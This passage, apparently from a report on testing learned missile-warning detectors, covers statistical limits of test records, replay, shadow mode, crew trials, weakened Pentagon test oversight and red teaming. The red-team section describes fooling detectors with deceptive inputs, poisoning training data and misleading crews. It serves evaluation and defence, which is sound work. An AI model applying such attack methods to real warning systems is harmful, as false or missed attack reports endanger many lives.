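Critics can fairly object that human decisions don't have failure rates the way pumps do. Hellman, who favors estimating such rates, concedes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a cooling pump either works or has failed, while crises vary continuously and depend on many human factors. He estimates a chance of about 25% that a Soviet submarine would have used its nuclear torpedo in 1962, partly because one of the two officers in the account wanted to, but nobody could justify choosing 25% over 5%.

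Hellman replies that rough numbers are good enough for the decision. He puts the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year. A risk of 1 in 100 million would be acceptable, and a government could tell the two cases apart even with an estimate that is off by a factor of 100. He also argues that near misses provide usable data. Before the Concorde crash in 2000, Concorde tires had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of tires on ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have seen the danger from these failures before any crash.

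This is a good defense of using rough estimates to warn of a risk, but not of using them to certify a system. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 can show that a limit of 1 in 10 million is far out of reach, but not that a design meets it. The National Academies also note that Hellman's approach has not yet been widely tested.

Better mathematics can't make up for the shortage of crises. The National Academies point out that forecasters can correct weather models against what happens, but that there are almost no data of that kind for nuclear risk. They think narrower questions are easier to answer, such as how often a particular detector at a border crossing gives a false positive. The equivalent for missile warning would be the false alarm rate on recorded satellite data. That rate covers only the first steps of the tree, and the rest would still depend on judgement.

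A precise figure can also reassure people who ought to worry. Marsh's estimate of 19,467 years is given to five digits but depends on an independence assumption that nobody had tested. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, so they would keep layers of redundant safeguards. They add that promises to keep a human in control also create a false sense of security, and include no number that anyone could check.

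They also anticipate that states may be unable to quantify the risk confidently, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable. They think the effort would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is inadequate. That is right, and the sums above suggest that states would indeed find this. But the practical value of the effort depends on states agreeing beforehand what happens if a developer can't show that the limit is met. Without such a rule, a government that wanted the software could treat the lack of proof as a reason to drop the limit.

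## Calculating what a test record can prove

A test record contains the number of errors and the exposure, which is the operating time or number of trials in which errors could have occurred. These two numbers are enough to calculate how high the true error rate might still be. The calculation also shows why testing alone can't confirm error rates as low as those in the previous section.

### A record with no errors

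Suppose a detector runs for *T* years without a false alarm. If false alarms arrive at random at an average rate of *x* a year, the chance of such a clean record is *e*<sup>−*xT*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when

$$e^{-xT}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

If a detector raises no false alarms in *T* years of testing, the upper bound on its false alarm rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*T* per year, because a detector with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm in that time. To show that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 years, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 years without one. Ten years without a false alarm show only that they occur less than once in 3.3 years.

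For missed detections, the exposure is the number of launches. A detector that misses a fraction *p* of launches will detect all of *n* launches with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, this probability drops below 5% at 299 launches, so detecting 299 launches without a miss shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 launches without a miss.

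*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries has a 73% chance of giving none on a test with 313 prompts. A detector that misses one launch in 1,000 has the same chance of detecting every launch in a test with 313 launches.

The probability that the rate is below a 95% confidence bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what one believed beforehand, as the predictive value of an alarm does.

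### Records that contain errors

If errors occurred, the upper bound is the highest error rate at which the same test would still have a 5% chance of producing that many errors or fewer. Solving the left-hand equation for *p* gives the bound for *k* misses in *n* launches, and solving the right-hand equation for *x* gives the bound for *k* false alarms in *T* years.

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05\qquad\qquad\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{(xT)^{i}}{i!}e^{-xT}=0.05$$

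The binomial version on the left is the Clopper-Pearson bound, and the Poisson version on the right is its equivalent for events spread over time. Every error raises the exposure needed for the same claim:

| Errors in the record | Years needed to show false alarms come less than once in 1,000 years | Launches needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 299 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 473 |
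| 2 | 6,300 | 628 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 773 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,049 |

A 95% interval with both a lower and an upper end allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The senators counted four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. Four or fewer conferences would occur 2.5% of the time if the expected number for that period were 10.2, and four or more would occur 2.5% of the time if it were 1.09. Dividing both expected numbers by 1.5 years gives the range of 0.7 to 6.8 a year quoted earlier.

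Good detectors can fail these tests by chance. *Available Guardrails* (2026) calculates in advance the chance that a machine learning system with a given true error rate will pass. A detector that misses only 0.1% of launches, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 299 and failing. If the plan allows one miss in 473 launches, the same detector fails only 8% of the time. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, though. A tester who plans for 299 launches, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473 will pass a detector with a 1% miss rate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies learned control software, adds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed error rate approaches the limit.

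For rare errors, exact formulas give much tighter bounds than general-purpose ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that it describes as notoriously conservative. By that formula, 299 launches without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 7%, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 15,000 launches.

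### Quiet days and real launches

Every peacetime day is an easily scored trial for false alarms, because any report of an attack on a day without one is false. False alarms at the level of tracks are frequent enough to measure in a short test. Personnel handle more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, so one month's count gives the average rate to within about 2.5% if the events are independent.

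False attack reports are the difficult case because they are rare and the test record grows only in real time. Counting decisions instead of years doesn't shorten the test. At one decision every ten minutes, 3,000 years contain 158 million decisions, and all of them must be free of false reports. Running ten copies of the software doesn't help either if all ten receive the same satellite data, since one odd reflection would cause the same error in every copy. Even if the American warning system had never raised a false alarm in its 65 years, that record would only show that the rate is below once in 22 years.

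A detector can miss a launch only when one occurs. At about five real events a month, the rate the Space Systems Command figures imply, it would take about 5 years to record 299 launches, and 2,995 would take about 50. As with the Cold War record, the tester also needs a separate list of launches to compare with the detector's reports.

The bigger problem is that most of these launches are unlike an attack. They are tests and space launches, usually of one rocket at a time and often from a known site. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, some from submarines in unexpected places. The 1% bound applies to launches like those in the record, and the statistics cannot show whether it also applies to an attack. The tester must also decide what counts as one trial. A detector that picks up 199 of 200 missiles in an attack has still detected the attack, and one that picks up none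 has made one missed detection rather than 200.

### Why testing can't reach very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If that is its exact failure rate, a test of one copy should take about 1.14 million years to produce its first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies should take 114 years. Most warning requirements would be about as hard to show. The example in the last section allowed one convincing false attack in 100,000 years, which is about 1 in a billion per hour, and testing more copies would not shorten the wait because they would all watch the same sky.

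Engineers can extrapolate a program's failure rate from the bugs they fix during testing, but reaching a very low rate can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would become reliable enough for the flight computer after testers removed 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

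They did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly. Warning software partly fits this description. At 6,500 events a month, 3,000 years contain 234 million events, which a computer taking a tenth of a second over each would finish in nine months. Realistic events are therefore in shorter supply than computing time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that when simulated tests are easy to run, much of the doubt moves to whether the test equipment and the rule for scoring answers can be trusted.

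Their original article, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So after ten years without a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 50%. To be 99% sure of having none in the next ten years, the observer would need to have seen 990 years without a false alarm.

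What testers can show depends on how much relevant exposure they can get, and they can get very little for false attack reports. Neither argument sets a fixed numerical limit, and Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2011 that readers kept attributing one to them.

### Assumptions in place of missing years

People have proposed several ways to claim more than the test record can support, and each substitutes an assumption for the missing data.

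A developer's success with earlier systems is modest evidence that its next one will succeed, and only if the new system is comparable to the old ones. Assuming the same kind of initial ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds after *n* successes in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which leaves an 8% chance of failure after ten successes. No country has built ten comparable learned warning systems, and even if one had, nobody could have confirmed that they met such low error rates.

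**Conservative Bayesian inference.** An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible error rate, which few assessors could defend. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a belief that there is evidence for, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is no higher than *ε*". The mathematics then finds the least favorable full set of probabilities that fits this statement. For a clean record of *T* years and a limit of *x*, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least

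$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}+(1-\theta)e^{-xT}}$$

where *θ* is the initial confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to self-driving cars. Showing at 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death by the classical method. It takes 69 million if the assessor begins 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people, and 476 million if only 10% sure.

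The same approach can also be applied to false alarms. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a detector's false alarm rate is at most once in 100,000 years, and wants 95% confidence that it is below once in 1,000 years. The assessor then needs about 755 years without a false alarm, instead of 3,000. With an initial confidence of 10%, the assessor needs 5,200. Ten years without a false alarm would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.1%. The method is sound, but for targets this low, nearly all of the final confidence comes from the assessor's initial confidence.

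Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favorable beliefs differ from one claim to another. Beliefs chosen to be conservative about the yearly false alarm rate may be too optimistic about the chance of getting through the next ten years without a false alarm.

Multiplying the error rates of diverse redundant channels assumes that the detectors err independently, and testing that assumption is as hard as testing the pair. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly claim the 10-billion-hour figure.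 Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

Each detector in the worked example would raise about five false alarms in ten years. If none of one detector's five coincided with a false alarm from the other, up to 45% of its false alarms could still have a common cause. The second sensor is most useful when that share is below 0.2%. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separate teams produce software versions that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. This is a reason to prefer an infrared satellite and a radar to two algorithms using the same infrared data.

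Testing safeguards layer by layer, as in the last section, and combining the results in a model saves many trials if the layers fail independently. If none of 600 staged false attacks got past a filter and crew tested together, the test would show a failure rate below 1 in 200. If the filter and crew were tested separately, with 300 false attacks each and no failures, the combined bound would be about 1 in 40,000.

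Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out such bounds for AI agents that might carry out a dangerous task in several steps. Evaluators start the agent at each step and test whether it can complete that step. The bound holds only if the agent does no better at any step in real use than it did from the prepared starting point, whatever happened in earlier steps. They call this the transport assumption and say that the test does not check it. If a hidden factor makes all the steps succeed together, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives an answer that is far too low. In missile warning, a realistic simulated attack in the live data could be that factor.

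Formal proof can replace some of the testing. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate of 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion clean runs, but proving the program correct on all but a fraction of its inputs cuts the runs needed in proportion. If the proof covers 99.9% of inputs, 3 million runs on the remaining 0.1% are enough. This saves time only if the tester can generate those inputs. If they have to occur naturally, collecting 3 million of them still takes 3,000 years. The proof also holds only if its description of the program's surroundings is accurate.

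### What invalidates a count

Correlated trials make a record look longer than it is. Suppose that 300 detected launches consisted of ten launches of each of 30 rocket types, and that the software detects either every launch of a type or none. The tester then has 30 independent trials, and the bound on the miss rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Likewise, the three false alarms that the faulty chip caused in 1980 are evidence of only one fault.

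Assessors don't have to assume that trials are independent, but if they drop the assumption they have to state how likely the trials are to be correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to do this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that if the evidence for these beliefs about correlation is weak, a longer run of successes can eventually lower the confidence one can justify. This can happen because a very long run of successes is also what one would see if each trial merely repeated the one before.

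Launches that the model saw in training don't count, since it may have memorised them. If 150 of 299 test launches were in the training data, the remaining 149 support a bound of 2%, not 1%. Frames from the same launch must also not be split between the training and test data. A test set also becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose the version that scores best.

No amount of data on old missile types can bound a detector's miss rate on new ones. If a tenth of the missiles in an attack are of a type absent from the data, the detector could miss all of that type. Even if its miss rate on the other types is at most 1%, its overall miss rate could be almost 11%.

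Errors that nobody records make the bound too low. If crews log only half of the false alarms, an empty log over *T* years supports a bound of 6/*T*, twice the usual one. NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers until June 1980, so the earlier years support no bound on the rate of those errors.

A log that records errors without their type can also make a system look better than the evidence justifies. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. They examine how many error-free runs would restore an assessor's confidence after one error. If the log doesn't give the type of error, a finite number is enough. If it does, and the assessor has no evidence of how often a good monitor makes each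 type, no number is enough, because a good monitor might almost never make that error. A warning log should therefore record false alarms and misses separately.

### A model updated every six months

Retraining changes the detector, so strictly speaking its test record starts again. Suppose a developer installs a new version every January and July for ten years, and none of the twenty versions raises a false alarm or misses any of the 30 launches during its six months in service.

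The latest version has half a year of exposure and 30 launches. Taken alone, its record supports a false alarm rate below six a year and a miss rate below 9.5%, but neither bound will apply after the next update. If the developer adds up all ten years, the bounds are 0.3 false alarms a year and 0.5% of launches missed. Those figures are correct for the average of the twenty versions, but the government will be relying on the latest one, which could be much worse than the average.

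Zhao and colleagues have a theorem for the position in between, where the assessor is fairly sure that an update did no harm. To apply it here, suppose that the first version had instead stayed in service unchanged for longer. An assessor was 90% sure at the start that it would raise a false alarm at most once in 100 years. After 8.3 clean years, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below once in ten years. Then comes an update:

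| Confidence that the update made the false alarm rate no worse | Confidence in the once-in-ten-years claim on the day of the update | Further clean years needed to get back to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 84% | 15 |
| 80% | 73% | 22 |

No version lasts longer than six months, so even an assessor who is 99% sure about each update would never get back to 95% confidence. The doubts also add up, so if each of twenty updates independently has a 1% chance of making the system worse, there is only an 82% chance that none did. A longer record for the old version doesn't solve this. Zhao and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, a longer record increases the testing the new version needs, because the worst case becomes an excellent old version followed by a bad update.

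The developer's best option is to store the raw sensor data and run each new version on all of it. With ten years of recordings, a new version can be tested for false alarms over ten years of data in the time a computer takes to process them. The test is valid only if the developer keeps the recordings out of training, even though past false alarms are especially useful training data. A separate team could hold the recordings and report only whether a version passed. Replay still tests the detector only on past conditions and the sensors used to record them.

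After an update, the replay can also show how many launches the new version misses that the old one detected. *RubricWorld* (2026), which tests edits to AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers, uses the zero-error formula for this kind of comparison. It labels a result "unsupported" if the sample is so small that even a perfect score could not meet the limit. With a limit of 1%, the 30 launches since the last update would get that label however many of them the new version detected. The developer would need 299 stored launches that the old version had detected, and the new version would have to detect them all.

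## Testing with live launches, exercises and red teams

Replaying stored sensor data is the cheapest way to test a new detector, so it usually comes first. Later tests are closer to real use but slower, riskier or more expensive. They start with simulated attacks and real launches, followed by a period of running the detector alongside the old system, trials with crews, and monitoring in service. Passing any one of these tests does not prove that a detector is fit for use.

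### Recorded data

Replaying archived data reveals errors in raw detections and missile tracks. The main costs are storage, computing and labelling each stored event as a missile or not. Bad labels can make the results misleading. If the labels come from the old system's verdicts, any launch it missed is labelled as no launch. The test then counts a new detector's correct detection of that launch as a false alarm, and counts a miss as correct. If the archive kept only signals above the old threshold, the replay can't show whether a new detector would have caught fainter ones.

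The Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. Testers must keep a test dataset that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. It must include cases unlike those in the training data, and some of it may be synthetic.

The manual also requires test plans to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall (the detection probability). Accuracy is of little use here, because attacks are so rare that even a switched-off detector scores almost 100%. Precision, the predictive value calculated on the test set, depends on the mix of cases in that set. If half the test cases are attacks, the detector in the worked example has a precision of 99.999%, compared with about 0.2% in an ordinary year. Planners may add other metrics, and for missile warning they should add the number of false alarms per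 year.

### Simulated attacks in the working system

Testers can also feed a simulated attack into the network at the point where sensor data enter, then see what appears at the command posts. This can reveal false or garbled attack reports and show how the software handles hundreds of missiles at once.

Testing on a live warning system risks someone mistaking a simulation for an attack, as happened in November 1979. NORAD responded by moving software tests away from the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the $16 million test facility NORAD set up in Colorado Springs. Its computers did the same job as those in NORAD's underground headquarters at Cheyenne Mountain, so programmers could develop software and deliberately overload it without touching the live system. General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, also wanted the facility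 so that he could finish a computer upgrade, which was five years late, without disturbing operations.

GAO expected that false alerts caused by stray test data would not recur. That was reasonable, but testing on a separate set of computers can reveal only the faults they share with the live system. Software tests on a second set would not have found the chip that failed in 1980, for example. Some tests therefore have to use the live system, and everyone who might react to them needs advance notice.

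NORAD also stopped checking its communication lines with blank attack messages and switched to standard test messages, which are harder to mistake for warnings. The new messages show only that the line works, however, and no longer constantly exercise the format that a real warning would use. NORAD also added software to trace each warning through preparation, and a display showing its staff what the other command posts were receiving.

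In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), then head of GAO, told a House subcommittee that NORAD had addressed the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures but that "false events have not stopped". His public testimony gave no count, so it doesn't show whether false events had become rarer. He also said that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed data differently and could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained.

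Injecting an attack is a good way to find such differences, because testers can send the same data to every command post and compare the results without knowing which one is right. The 2024 manual lists this method as differential testing. The method fails when all the versions make the same mistake. Shared mistakes would be more likely if one learned model replaced several separately written programs.

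### Real launches

A real launch also tests the sensors, which an injected attack bypasses. It can reveal missed detections, late reports and wrong impact points. But range safety, security, cost and logistics constrain live tests, according to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees tests of new equipment under realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible".

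If a launch is announced, the crew knows when and where to look, and technicians have probably checked the sensors that morning, so the result shows the system at its best. A launch that the test director knows about but the crew doesn't is a fairer test of reporting times and human judgement, but it needs someone at each command post who can stop the crews from overreacting.

Foreign launches cost the tester nothing and often come without notice. They also show how the detector handles another country's missiles, which a domestically built target can only imitate. But the tester can't choose the missiles' type, number or direction.

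In 2019, Air Force testers evaluated the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) and its new ground software using both real events and approved simulations. DOT&E's *FY19 Air Force Programs* reports that the testers could not emulate some current emerging threats. This limited what they could learn from the test about those threats, even if the system detected ordinary launches well.

### Shadow mode

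A detector in shadow mode runs on live data beside the working system but issues no warnings. This tests it with the current sensors, weather and faults in the data feed, and its false alarms do no harm. The main drawback is that testing takes a long time. Even a full year without a false attack report would not prove the detector better than the American system of 1979 and 1980. Analysts must also investigate each case in which the two systems disagree.

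Looking only at disagreements makes both systems seem better than they are. Suppose 60 launches take place in a year and each system misses three, two of which are the same. Analysts who compare the systems learn of 58 launches and conclude that each system missed one of them, a miss rate of 1.7% instead of the true 5%. They need a separate list of launches to find the two that both systems missed.

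Shadow mode also leaves out the crew. If officers never see the new detector's output, the test can't show whether they would trust it too much or ignore it.

### Trials with crews

In an operational trial, the people who will use the equipment work with it under conditions close to normal duty. The trial can reveal confusing displays, slow reporting and wrong decisions, but it occupies trained crews for weeks. Public accounts of such trials for SBIRS come mainly from short entries in DOT&E's annual reports. DOT&E describes a 2012 evaluation that accompanied two operational trial periods, and DOT&E describes a longer one in 2016. The dates are enough to calculate what each test could have shown about false attack reports if it had recorded none:

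| Test | Length | Rate that a clean record could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| September to October 2012 | 15 days | 73 a year |
| June to August 2016 | 80 days | 14 a year |
| April to July 2019 | 96 days | 11 a year |

These tests had many other purposes, such as checking accuracy and ease of use, but a successful SBIRS trial is not evidence that false attack reports are rare.

DOT&E initially judged that the system "performed well" in the 2019 test, although it missed the thresholds for some operational measures. The full results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether those measures concerned false alarms, missed launches or something less serious. The Air Force's test center issued its classified report on 28 August 2019, and the Air Force accepted the software for operations the next day. DOT&E was still evaluating the data, so its independent judgement came too late to affect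 the decision.

The testers also drew on earlier testing by the contractor and the Air Force program office. It supplied data for 74% of the operational measures, and reusing that data saved an estimated 37 days. This is sensible when test time is scarce, provided that independent testers can check how the contractor collected and scored the data.

The testers assessed training and human factors with questionnaires, observations and interviews. These can show whether crews find a display confusing, but a crew's opinion of its own judgement is weak evidence that it would reject a convincing false alarm. Testing that requires presenting the crew with one. Crews expect something to happen during an exercise, however, so they may accept a false attack more readily than on an ordinary night and miss fewer real ones. Long, uneventful shifts would make the exercise more realistic but yield very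 few trials per week of crew time.

A detector's test-set scores don't establish how well it will perform when a crew uses it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, points out that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

### Monitoring after fielding

Once the detector is in service, monitoring can reveal false alarms that earlier tests were too short to catch. It can also reveal data drift, when incoming data become less like the training data, which a new satellite or a change of season could cause. The 2024 manual requires testers to support both timely drift detection and safeguards such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a way to return to an earlier version. All this needs permanent staff and a log that records errors properly.

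Automatic disengagement could be dangerous because a mass attack would look very unlike the training data, and a drift monitor might switch the detector off when it was needed. It would be safer for the monitor to alert the crew and leave the older software running beside the new. Monitoring also cannot reveal missed launches by itself.

Frequent software updates make validation harder because each one makes the system's past record a weaker guide to its current performance. According to a statement carried by SpaceWar, the FORGE ground software is more sensitive, and developers can now "continuously deliver enhancements into the operational system".

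Monitoring may also be the first chance to find faults that ground tests missed. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a network of small satellites to track missiles and relay data. *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, describes an internal report dated 16 January 2026 that found "a high probability of discovering mission-critical defects only after satellites are on-orbit". The report attributed this to production delays, trouble integrating software and a strategy that put delivery ahead of assured performance.

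This was a forecast that didn't concern AI specifically, and the story doesn't report any such defects found in orbit. But a detector that learned from healthy sensors could fail if a new satellite sent distorted data, and repairs in orbit are mostly limited to software. Launching in stages gives some protection, but only if the early satellites are in use long enough to show their faults before the next launches. With 42 of a planned 154 satellites in orbit, the agency paused launches in 2025, partly to apply lessons from the first ones.

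According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials overseeing the satellites due to replace SBIRS had not sought approval since October 2020 for the plan that should track the contractor's progress on software assurance. Without an up-to-date plan, it is harder to trace a fault found in orbit to the software check that should have caught it.

### The rules, and who applies them

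The 2024 manual implements the Department of Defense's general policy on operational testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual covers learned detectors for infrared data or tracks, but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) until test methods for them mature. Software that summarized warning data for crews would probably use generative AI, so the manual might not cover the part of the system that officers use most directly.

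Separate guidance covers tests during development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* dates from February 2025, and the department completed a guidebook on autonomous systems that September (Department of Defense, 2025). *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports a further manual on cyber testing. DOT&E said in March 2026 that it would re-examine and overhaul test policy and manuals, so the rules for AI may change soon.

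The office that oversees the tests has shrunk. Even before the cuts, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reorganized in a memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), to remove functions that he considered redundant or that the law did not require. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that he cut the office from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support. Staffing later rose to 45.

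GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the figures down by division, although its table adds up to only 89 positions before the cut. The space and strategic warfare division, whose title best fits missile warning, went from 14 positions to 3, and had 9 by January 2026. The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the dropped programs had finished testing or been cancelled, and DOT&E judged that others no longer needed its oversight.

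The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of these programs and of classified ones, and whether the office needs more secure workspace for classified work. Missile warning would be one of the first areas to benefit from the added oversight and workspace.

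GAO acknowledged that the reorganization streamlined some processes, and its finding about faulty weapons reaching troops concerns a risk, not a known case. Hegseth argues that buying faster means accepting more risk in procurement to reduce the risk in combat. This has some force for missile warning, since an old sensor may miss threats that a new one would catch. But troops will discover within weeks that a rifle jams, while a warning system might take years to produce its first false report of an attack, so early use can't replace much of the missing testing.

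On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, leaving outsiders less able to check test results (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). That period covers the SBIRS entries from 2012, 2016 and 2019. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is legitimate for warning sensors, but the SBIRS entries gave no detection thresholds, and they were almost the only public evidence that the system had missed some of its targets. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 August 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) called the cuts "costly and reckless" and demanded better justification.

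### Red teams

All the tests described so far assume that nobody is trying to make the detector fail. A red team is a group that tries to make it fail on behalf of the system's owner. The 2024 manual requires this kind of testing when evaluators assess whether an AI system would survive in combat. It specifies deceptive inputs, corrupted training data, and attempts to learn about the model by querying it or extracting information from it.

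The planners have to write down the goal, the team's access and the rule for success before the exercise starts. Otherwise people can argue afterwards about whether a half-successful attack counted. Plans for two exercises might look like this:

| | Causing a false alarm | Causing a missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The command post receives an attack report with no missile in flight | A recorded launch goes unreported |
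| Access | Public knowledge and the system's outputs | The model, its training data and its design documents |
| Success | The report has at least medium confidence and the crew accepts it | No report appears before the agreed deadline |
| Partial success | The report appears but the crew rejects it | The report appears late or gives the wrong impact area |
| Record | Every attempt, the hours spent and what the crew noticed | Every attempt, the hours spent and which safeguards reacted |

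Giving a red team restricted access to the warning system shows what an outsider with similar access might manage, but full access gives the team the best chance of finding flaws in the time available. A government should also assume that a capable enemy may eventually steal the design. The exercise should run on a separate test network. If it has to involve the live network, every command post needs staff who know about the exercise and have the authority to stop it.

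Deceptive inputs make something harmless resemble a missile, or a missile resemble clutter. A red team can easily try many of them on stored data, but success there doesn't prove that the same deception would work on a real sensor viewing it through the atmosphere.

Corrupted training data are harder to test for, because the detector may behave normally except in the cases the attacker chose. A good score on the test set therefore doesn't rule out corruption. The red team can plant harmless changes in a copy of the training data and record how many the developers find. This measures how well the developers' checks work, but it can't show that the real training data are clean.

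The red team can also try to mislead the officers instead of attacking the software, for example with a believable but false explanation for what they see. Because a crew can reach the right answer by luck, testers should score whether it consulted the separate sensor feeds and how long it took, as well as whether the final decision was right.

Red teams are valuable because they can prove that a flaw exists, but their results can't be turned into an error rate, whether or not the attacks succeed. Two successes in 40 attempts don't mean that the detector fails 5% of the time. The calculation that gives a miss rate below 1% after 299 detected launches assumes that the trials represent the launches the system will face. A red team picks its attacks deliberately, and 299 variations on one idea are closer to a single trial than to 299. An enemy also picks deliberately, looking for an attack that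 works and then using it.

Testers can get a narrower figure by fixing one attack and repeating it under randomly chosen conditions. They might find that it fools the detector in 30% of recorded weather conditions. That is a valid error rate for that attack, but it doesn't include the chance that an enemy will use it.

Two red teams working separately can also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all flaws. Its 10 flaws then imply a total of about 20:

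$$N\approx\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Together the teams found 16 flaws, which leaves about four undiscovered. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that neither team influences the other. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Four is therefore better treated as a minimum, and it excludes any kind of flaw that neither team would have thought to look for.

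## Estimating rare errors by simulation

Computers can simulate periods without an attack much faster than real time, so simulation might supply the thousands of years of observation that live tests can't. A simulator draws random conditions, such as cloud cover, fires and sensor noise. It then computes the data that satellites or radars would send under those conditions and passes them to the detector. The tester counts how often the detector reports an attack that isn't there.

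### Why plain simulation fails

In the simplest version, called direct Monte Carlo, the tester divides the number of false attack reports by the number of runs. If the true probability is *p* and there are *N* runs, the estimate typically misses by a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

according to Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. Take the worked detector with a stricter threshold, so that it falsely reports an attack in 1 of 100 million ten-minute decisions, or once in about 1,900 years. To estimate that probability to within about 10%, the tester has to see about 100 false reports, and that takes 10 billion runs. If each run takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers would finish in 12 days. If a realistic scene takes a minute to simulate, they would need 19 years, and they would have to start again for each new version of the software.

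Estimating the missed-detection rate takes fewer simulations. If the detector misses 0.1% of attacks, 100,000 simulated attacks give the same precision. The faster methods therefore matter mostly for false alarms. For missed detections, the difficulty is knowing what a real attack would look like to the sensors.

### Importance sampling

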